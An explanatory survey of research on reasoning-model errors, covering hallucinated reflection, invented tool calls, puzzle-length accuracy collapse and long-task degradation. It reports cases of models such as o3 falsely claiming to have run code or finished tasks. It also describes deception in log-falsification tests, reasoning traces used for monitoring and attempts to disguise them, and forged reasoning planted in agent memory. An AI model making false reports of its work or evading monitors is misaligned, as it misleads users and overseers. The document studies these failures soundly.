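Reasoning models often recheck their work, but this does not necessarily bring in new evidence. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, using questions about Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. In one case, they asked DeepSeek-R1 which earlier document RFC 3866 had replaced. The model recalled the title as one about email headers, but the document is about language tags in a directory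 protocol. It hesitated several times and wrote "let me check", then described a web search and quoted a result containing the same false title. It wrongly answered that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

R1 had generated the invented search result from the same mistaken idea that the result appeared to confirm independently. Its traces contained an average of 9.3 moments of explicit reflection on questions it consistently got wrong, compared with 4.4 on questions it consistently got right. This does not show that reflection caused the errors, because the questions it got wrong asked for details such as dates and document numbers, while the ones it got right were "why" questions. Models may also reflect more when they are unsure.

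Lu and colleagues also wrote 863 questions that each contained three false statements. R1 corrected all three in all five attempts on only 92 questions (11%). On 484 others, it failed to correct them in at least four of the five attempts. Even in this second group, R1 corrected or rejected about three-quarters of the planted errors, but each trace also contained about five false claims that R1 itself had introduced, and it adopted more than half of those. The most important false claims appeared about twice per trace.

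The researchers then inserted corrections into faulty traces and let R1 continue. R1 accepted 71.83% of the edits, but the hallucination was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. Yu and colleagues point out that the percentages have different denominators, so they do not give the chance that an accepted edit will repair the answer. Earlier edits had more influence than later ones.

Lu and colleagues say the failures occur because the model cannot judge what it knows. A simpler explanation is that correcting one error leaves others in place. The hallucinated traces contained about seven false claims on average. In one example, R1 accepted the correction and dropped a false claim, but another error still led to a wrong answer. The remainder problem has the same difficulty, with four wrong values to correct.

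Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for signs of such errors inside a model. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can convert the state at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. Sun and colleagues score each reasoning step by how much these predictions still change in the later layers:

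reasoning score = average of JSD(final prediction, prediction at a later layer)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A step's score is the average JSD over all its tokens and a selection of later layers. Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as shallow pattern matching and a higher score as deeper reasoning. Steps in which an irrelevant remark had misled the model on a mathematics problem scored lower than other steps, which supports this interpretation.

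Scores fluctuated more at the start of hallucinated traces. Fluctuation here is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. For example, scores of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 give about 0.08, while 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0 have the same mean but give about 0.74. Very high scores were also a sign of hallucination. Steps where the score jumped suddenly often replaced a correct step with a wrong one.

Later in hallucinated traces, the model gave more weight to earlier steps with unusually low or high reasoning scores. Sun and colleagues call this incorrect backtracking, but their measure does not show whether those earlier steps were wrong. Both patterns are associations, so they may help to detect hallucinations without causing them. The researchers blame training that rewards only the final answer. Adding a reward based on the reasoning score reduced hallucination, but this does not establish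 how the patterns arose.

Direct evidence that models reuse errors is limited. Yu and colleagues found it in only one setting, where an attacker planted forged reasoning in an agent's memory and the agent later used that reasoning. The experiment does not show how often ordinary mistakes spread, so it leaves open whether errors compound as problems grow.

### Calls to tools that do not exist

A model uses a tool by generating a request in a set format, which other software then carries out. It generates the request token by token, like any other text, so it can name a tool that does not exist or make up the tool's output. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured this with a benchmark called SimpleToolHalluBench. They selected 296 tools and wrote requests that a model could not fulfil without them. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant one in the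 other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both tests was to say that the necessary tool was missing. A model judge counted how often models invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

| Model | What changed | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct-answering version → version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
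| Llama 3.1-8B | Direct-answering version → version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before → after tool training without reasoning | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before → after tool training with reasoning | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |

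Every rate rose, but some comparisons are more informative than others. The distilled models differ from the direct-answering ones in training as well as reasoning. The Qwen3 comparisons use the same model in both conditions, but some of the differences are small. For Qwen3-8B with no tool, the increase from 4.1% to 5.4% is four more requests out of 296.

The last two rows come from the closest thing to a controlled training experiment. Yin and colleagues trained the same model twice by reinforcement learning, with the same data, reward and settings, but required only one version to write out its reasoning before calling a tool. That version hallucinated far more. It also learned the training task much better, improving its score from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28. It may therefore have developed a stronger habit of calling tools because it learned more from the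 training. Comparing the two versions at equal task scores would help separate this from the effect of reasoning.

Training the same model only on school mathematics problems also increased its tool hallucinations, so the effect did not depend on training with tools. However, the requests in the no-tool test named the missing tool, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool", which may have made models more likely to respond as if it were available.

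When no tools were provided, the reasoning-trained model invented one in 90.2% of cases. An explicit instruction not to use tools missing from the prompt lowered this rate only to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The experiments covered small models and single calls, so they do not show how often current agents invent tools in longer tasks.

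### False reports of completed work

Software can reject a call to a tool that does not exist, but it may have nothing to reject when a model only tells the user that it ran code. Transluce, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that a prerelease version of o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for GPT-5 (2025) that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had finished tasks when it had not, and fabricated past experiences.

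To reduce this behaviour in GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. It then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 on several tests. One removed the images from questions about charts. Another disabled the browsing tools or made them return errors, and a third set coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, such as missing network access. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

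| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% |

These are large improvements, but the tests resemble the situations that OpenAI used in training. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 recognised 53% of them, compared with 44% for o3.

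OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over reasoning traces from conversations representative of real use, and it flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. On a separate internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If deception is rarer in ordinary use than in that dataset, a smaller share of the flags would be correct there, so the 4.8% and 2.1% figures are only rough estimates.

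OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a newer way to look for such problems before a release. OpenAI took anonymised user conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking and had the new model regenerate the last reply in each. Software then labelled each new reply for deceptive behaviour, including using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to cause a very large increase in such behaviour. This assurance is limited because a replayed conversation cannot fully recreate the original tools and circumstances.

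### When a false report is evidence of deception

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. By this definition, a false report can be deceptive regardless of its cause. Yu and colleagues use the stricter definition from the first section, which also requires evidence of intent.

A model may falsely report "I ran the tests and they all passed" for several reasons. It may have lost track of which steps it completed, or it may have produced the kind of report that usually follows a programming task. Training may have rewarded confident reports that a grader could not verify. The model may also have known that it had not run the tests and reported success to achieve some goal. A reader cannot tell which explanation is right from the sentence alone, even if the model repeats it when a user objects, because an honest error can also persist.

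Researchers can get better evidence by changing the situation and seeing how the model responds. They can vary whether the model has the information needed to recognise that its report is false, change what it gains from the falsehood, or clarify the instructions to see whether it had misunderstood the task. If false reports become more common only when the model has that information and can benefit from misleading someone, deception becomes a more plausible explanation.

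Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 behaved deceptively in 3.4% of runs of a log falsification test when its instructions stated a goal weakly. The rate rose to 21% when the instructions stated the goal more strongly, such as by telling the model that nothing else matters. Random errors would not explain this increase. However, the model may have treated the stronger wording as permission to break ordinary rules, so the result does not by itself show a lasting tendency to deceive.

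Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini a piece of code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They argue that difficult requests like this often reveal intentional deception in a model's reasoning trace, whereas without a trace it can be unclear whether a false claim is a hallucination, an attempt to please the user or a deliberate deception. A trace in which a model notes that it has not run the code, then plans to report a result anyway, would be much stronger evidence of deception than the false result alone. But this argument depends on how well the trace reflects what the model is doing.

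### How far a trace can be trusted

A reader can find mistakes in a trace without assuming that it records the model's hidden computation. For example, anyone can verify that 1024 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, whatever caused the model to write 29. Showing that a particular step caused the answer is harder. Yu and colleagues say this requires changing the step and observing whether the answer changes.

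A model's reasoning trace sometimes seems to make little difference to its answer. *FREAK* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination in models that process images, tracked how likely a model was to choose the correct option after each step of its reasoning. In about 77% of the errors made by one reasoning model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, the model started with a wrong choice, and the probability of that choice stayed the same throughout the trace. *FREAK* also found cases where content that a model hallucinated late in its reasoning overturned an initially correct judgement.

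Traces nevertheless contain useful information. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tested whether a second model, acting as a monitor, could detect various kinds of behaviour across 24 environments. Monitors that read the trace were substantially more informative than monitors given only the model's actions and final outputs. The trace-reading monitors worked somewhat less well on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-5, but slightly better than on GPT-5.2.

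In one set of tests, some of the monitor's apparent mistakes were cases where GPT-5.4's trace mentioned a hint and seemed to use it, but a grader detected no effect on the answer. OpenAI thinks the grader may have missed subtle effects, but could not rule out that the model had overstated its use of the hint. A trace may therefore include influences that had no effect on the answer, as well as omit real ones.

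Models might also learn to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI tested this by asking GPT-5.4 to write its trace under constraints such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The model succeeded in 0.3% of traces that were 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2. This suggests it had little ability to shape a long trace on request. But a trace can be misleading even if the model has not deliberately altered it, so the result does not show that the trace is accurate.

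When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it still used traces for monitoring but said its latest results showed the need for auditing methods that go beyond them. One such method is already available for invented actions. If the surrounding software logs every tool call, auditors can check the log to see whether the model ran the code, even if the provider hides the trace.

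## Why does accuracy collapse when a puzzle gets larger?

Larger puzzles usually take more moves to solve, and one wrong move can ruin the solution. Even a model that rarely makes a mistake will therefore fail most of the time once the solution is long enough. This explains much of the measured collapse, but not all of it. Models also fail on some puzzles that take only 11 moves, and they sometimes reason less as puzzles get harder.

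### Apple's experiment with four puzzles

The best-known evidence comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), which tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the basic task.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
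| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for N = 3 |
| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to N |

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the direct-answering DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models had no tools. A simulator carried out the moves in each answer and rejected the answer if any move broke the rules or the puzzle ended up unsolved.

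On small puzzles, the direct-answering models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, so reasoning only delayed the collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks.

On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early in its reasoning trace and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found correct solutions later, and beyond the size at which accuracy collapsed, it found none. The reasoning models' traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the collapse, even though most were well below the token limit. This drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

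Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one, but accuracy on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping collapsed at about the same size as before. However, the Checker Jumping algorithm was a trial-and-error search that backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm generates the correct moves directly, so it better tests whether a model can carry out known steps.

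### Objections and replies

Critics argued that the experiment's design had produced the collapse, first because the models ran out of tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper, but replied that the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take only 127 or 255 moves. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the models typically made their first wrong move within about the first 100.

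Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the token limit, but attributes this to the models cutting their answers short. One model ended its list of moves early "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong move in the middle of one.

Some estimates put the limit much lower. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) calculates that 64,000 tokens are enough for only seven or eight disks, assuming a model writes out the full list of moves at every step. Lawsen dropped a similar assumption after commenters pointed out that models go straight to the final list on large puzzles.

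Another objection was that the study had counted failures on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, which are those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too, but replied that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings.

Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest one.

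The critics also showed that models could do much better when allowed to write a program. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models tested had "very high accuracy" and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for firm conclusions. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave River Crossing puzzles to o4-mini. Without tools, it failed with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible, as other models had done with graph colouring. With Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat after its simulation exposed a mistake in its first plan. GPT-4o, a direct-answering model, had the same tool but gave an invalid solution to that puzzle. These individual cases do not show how often either model succeeds.

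Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test reasoning without aids, like a teacher who makes students solve by hand integrals that software could solve. They added that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data. The two sides are measuring different abilities, since a model may be able to write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi and still be unable to list a thousand moves without a mistake. A user who only needs the solution can let the model run the program, but the Apple result still matters wherever a model has to work through many steps by itself.

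The last major objection was that software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so a long list of moves gives it many chances to pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues therefore reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. R1 did slightly worse on the Tower of Hanoi, where its accuracy collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9, and much worse in Blocks World, where it collapsed at 4 blocks instead of 30. With random sampling, R1 had solved 18.2% of the 8-disk attempts and 44.1% of the 4-block attempts.

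These results suggest that random token choice was not the main cause. Small errors could still have accumulated, because the most probable token can also be wrong. The test is also quite crude, because each puzzle size had only one starting position and a model at temperature zero should give nearly the same answer every time. One wrong answer would therefore look like a complete collapse, which may explain the strange result for four blocks.

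### How small errors add up

Khan and colleagues argue that the Apple results needed a baseline showing how quickly accuracy would fall from ordinary mistakes alone. Let p be the step accuracy, the probability of getting one move right. If this probability is the same at every step, does not depend on earlier steps, and the model cannot recover from a mistake, then

probability of n correct steps = pⁿ

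Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the horizon length at a 50% success rate:

n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. But each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so making a tenth as many mistakes lets the model solve puzzles with only about three more disks.

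| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% step accuracy | Chance of success at 99.9% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its success rate falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's accuracy on each move has not changed. The formula also suggests why giving models the Hanoi algorithm did not help. If a model already knows the method and fails because it makes slips, telling it the method again will not prevent them.

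River Crossing does not fit this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%. At that accuracy, it would have a 98% chance of solving River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. But it failed that puzzle, making its first mistake as early as the fourth move.

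Each step is harder in River Crossing than in the Tower of Hanoi. A simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing the model must choose among several boatloads and check who would be left together. Shojaee and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models might have seen few of them in training.

The position of the mistakes is also hard to explain with constant step accuracy, which would put the first mistake at about the same point however many disks there are. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed within 50 with twelve. The formula doesn't explain why reasoning traces became shorter near the collapse, either.

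In practice, steps are not independent. A model can correct an earlier mistake, or the mistake can make new ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning that the next section covers. The formula also no longer applies to the whole task if a protocol catches each mistake before the next step. One system completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves this way.

### Errors that build up with length

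Later experiments tested how errors depend on the length of the answer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, kept the Tower of Hanoi at ten disks and asked for only the first c moves. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased for all three models tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). Since the number of disks and the rule stayed the same, this is good evidence that the length of the answer alone can cause a collapse.

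However, constant step accuracy did not fit their data well. Raju and Netrapalli propose that the errors come from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it generates the next one. If attention is slightly off each time, the small errors can accumulate until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways in which a token can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

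accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

With r = 0.0001, the new formula gives an accuracy of 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A model with constant step accuracy and the same 63% at 100 moves would get about 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Accuracy under the new formula stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, which looks more like a collapse.

The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The formula worked once the prompt made the model follow a particular method, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Gemini had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. They inferred the attention errors from the models' accuracy, and another mechanism might produce a similar curve. Still, one experiment supports the idea. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its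 place value during multiplication, which should make it easier to attend to the right digit. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### The "Deterministic Horizon"

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, propose instead that each step is riskier than the one before. Their main test, PermutationProbe, asks a model to rearrange 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. They assume that the error rate at step d is

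ε(d) = ε₀ + γ × d ÷ L

where ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ controls how fast errors grow, and L is roughly the number of steps over which the model can keep track of its own work. For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step.

The probability of m correct steps in a row is the product of the success probabilities, 1 − ε(d), for each step. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the error rates:

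P(no errors in m steps) ≤ exp(−m × ε₀ − γ × m(m + 1) ÷ (2L))

The first term in the exponent comes from the starting error rate, and the second from its growth. For GPT-4o, the limit falls to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with about 34 if the error rate had stayed at 2%. For a 95% chance of success, the limit allows only two steps.

Guo and colleagues define the deterministic horizon as the depth at which a model's measured accuracy falls to 50%. Across 12 models, it ranged from 19 steps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. The formula puts an upper limit on the chance of a trace with no errors, while the measurements count correct final answers, so a model that makes a mistake and recovers can exceed that limit. The formula closely matches the results for GPT-4o, but this is not independent confirmation because the researchers fitted the formula to the same results.

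They argue that the error rate grows because attention becomes more spread out as the trace gets longer. The spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to the most relevant tokens, which they did not measure separately.

They also argue that the limit comes from the models' architecture, because other remedies did little:

| Change | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
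|---|---|
| Telling the model how many swaps it needs | 3.6 to 6.9 |
| Encouraging longer reasoning | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Training on 5,000 worked solutions | 0.9 |

The training result comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they would need larger models and more training data to distinguish a limit of the architecture from a lack of data.

Tools helped far more. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% by themselves and 76–94% with a tool. But the tool was a program that finds an exact solution, so the model only had to pass it the puzzle and copy the answer correctly. This gain is therefore the most a tool could provide, and a model that had to write its own solver might gain less. The tool also helped at every depth tested, so models did not do better without it even below the horizon.

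The models' most common failure was losing track of the current arrangement (35%), followed by applying a swap incorrectly (27%). In another 21% of failures, they stopped too soon, which fits Lawsen's point that some models give up before reaching a limit. *LEAD* (2026) makes models write down each move and its result in the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so researchers can separate errors in choosing a move from errors in tracking its result.

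Guo and colleagues claim the range of 19 to 31 steps only for tasks in which a model must track an exact state, not as a general limit on reasoning, and warn that the numbers depend on the prompt. The range varies even among such tasks, since Claude 3.7 could make more than 100 correct Hanoi moves. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 models with downloadable weights on chains of logical steps, and most were at or near 100% accuracy up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell to 70%, while the direct-answering models stayed at 100%.

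### Newer models and other puzzles

Developers have since replaced the models in the Apple study and the ones Guo and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5). The Apple thresholds therefore describe models from early 2025. The reasoning models in the horizon study ran at medium effort, so they might have gone further at a higher setting.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested some newer models on a wider range of puzzles. They used nine kinds, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and graph colouring, at five or more levels of difficulty. Programs checked every answer against fixed rules. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%, both well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model also in the Apple study. Average accuracy fell most sharply between the third and fourth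 levels.

The models' strengths varied by puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic problem, up to level 6, but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4, which Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 solved. DeepSeek was the only model to solve Rubik's Cube at level 6. These results make it unlikely that each model has one fixed limit for every kind of puzzle.

The sharp drop is hard to interpret because Utsho and colleagues do not report how many attempts each result is based on or what puzzle size each level represents. If level 4 puzzles were much larger than level 3 puzzles, accuracy could drop suddenly between the two levels even if it declines gradually as puzzles grow.

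They also use "collapse" for an answer that is incomplete or that their software can't read, so some collapses may be formatting problems. Shojaee and colleagues, by contrast, left out answers in the wrong format. Formatting might also explain why four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku, but the results do not settle this. The program that checks Checker Jumping is also too lenient, because it accepts a jump over any piece when the rules allow a jump only over a piece of the other colour.

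More recent evidence suggests that reasoning can help a model solve much longer problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on long chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. Changing the reasoning setting from none to low raised accuracy by 20.6 percentage points. At high effort, the model got 94% right on chains of length 2,048. When the researchers put the same problems in a logically equivalent form, accuracy fell to 65%, although none of the answers had been cut off. Length alone can't explain this drop, because it was the same in both versions.

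Another of the study's tests allowed 24,000 tokens per answer, and token limits still mattered. At least 99.6% of the finished answers were correct, but counting unfinished ones as wrong lowered accuracy to 87.0% on the original prompts and 79.1% on the equivalent ones. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5.4, and the section on code execution and proof checkers describes an experiment with Boolean circuits on 2026 frontier models.

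## Why do models lose coherence on long tasks?

Models fail on long tasks partly because small errors add up. Their accuracy on each step can also fall as the task goes on, either because earlier mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes or because a longer context makes the information they need harder to find. Real tasks mix these causes, so researchers have used simple artificial tasks to separate them.

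### A running total with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can make one. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the words supplied the plan and the dictionary the facts, the model only had to execute the steps.

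Suppose "apple" is 12, "chair" is −30 and "river" is 25. The correct running totals are 12, −18 and 7. A model that answers 12, −8 and 17 has made one mistake, at "chair", and has then correctly added 25 to its wrong total. Sinha and colleagues count the last step as correct in their measure of step accuracy, so carrying the earlier mistake forward does not lower the score further, but the task as a whole still counts as a failure.

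This test covered seven direct-answering models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its tasks, which implies an average step accuracy of about 95% or less. Larger models lasted more turns, although most of the smaller ones could also do a single step almost perfectly. Step accuracy itself fell as the turns went on.

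### How earlier mistakes cause new ones

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the models' histories with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right and accuracy is still lower than at turn 1, the longer context is the likely cause. If accuracy at turn 100 falls as the share of wrong answers rises, length cannot explain the difference, because all the histories are equally long.

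Both effects appeared. Length mattered less for larger models, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But even these got worse as the researchers added more errors to the history, which is the self-conditioning effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. The same tendency is useful when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

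Because the researchers chose the errors, this is stronger causal evidence than most existing evidence on errors in reasoning traces. The planted errors might still differ from those a model would make by itself.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With their reasoning mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect in models that answer directly. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to give the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that the model may benefit because the software deletes its old reasoning traces, so it thinks about each turn afresh. They found no references to earlier answers in the traces they inspected.

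When keeping a running total, a model can easily ignore its earlier answers, because all the words are still in the context and it can add them up again. An agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email can't start over in the same way, so the result does not establish that reasoning protects agents from their own mistakes in general.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. These figures are from 2025, and models have since improved at working without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks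 that probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. That test used different tasks, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Does a shorter history help or hurt?

If old mistakes cause new ones, deleting the old turns should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this by keeping only the most recent turns in Gemma 3 12B's context. The model lasted longer as they shortened the history. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found the opposite.

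Mittal tested nine older models, from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3. Three of the tasks gave the model a series of instructions for updating several account balances, tracking one variable through successive changes, or editing a short text. Each task came in three versions with the same number of steps. The table shows how much the odds of success fell each time the number of steps doubled, calculated from the slopes Mittal reports.

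| Version | Fall in the odds of success per doubling |
|---|---|
| One instruction per turn, full history | 36% |
| One instruction per turn, shortened history plus the current state | 50% |
| All instructions in one prompt | 33% |

For example, if a model succeeds 80% of the time, doubling the number of steps lowers its success rate to about 72% with the full history and 67% with the shortened one. Putting everything in one prompt produced worse results overall, but the decline was about as steep as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context, and warns developers against cutting an agent's history to save money.

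The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested also coped well with a long history if it was correct. In their task, the latest running total contains everything the model needs for the next step, so dropping old turns removes old errors and nothing useful. Mittal scored the final answer, which a model that can still see every instruction may work out again despite an earlier mistake. A model with a shortened history depends on the state passed along to it, and may be unable to correct an error in that state.

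This difference between the tasks could explain the opposite results, but neither study tested both setups on the same task. Mittal also did not vary the number of errors in the history, so the experiment does not rule out self-conditioning.

A fourth task was closer to what agents do. The model used a tool to inspect a point in a hidden chain, learned where to go next, and repeated this until it had taken the required number of steps.

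| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models always succeeded at two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time at 16 steps. The exact percentages are not very reliable. All of them are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 15 attempts, and Qwen2.5-7B scored higher at 16 steps (33%) than at four (7%).

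Mittal found that assuming constant step accuracy described the decline best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Self-conditioning could cause this fall, but so could a single early error if Mittal counted a correct update to a wrong state as wrong, which the paper does not specify. Mittal's projections for other benchmarks are unreliable because they don't follow from the stated formula. With the average step accuracy of 61%, the chance of completing eight steps would be about 2%, not the 42% Mittal gives.

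### Do agents fail faster than independent errors predict?

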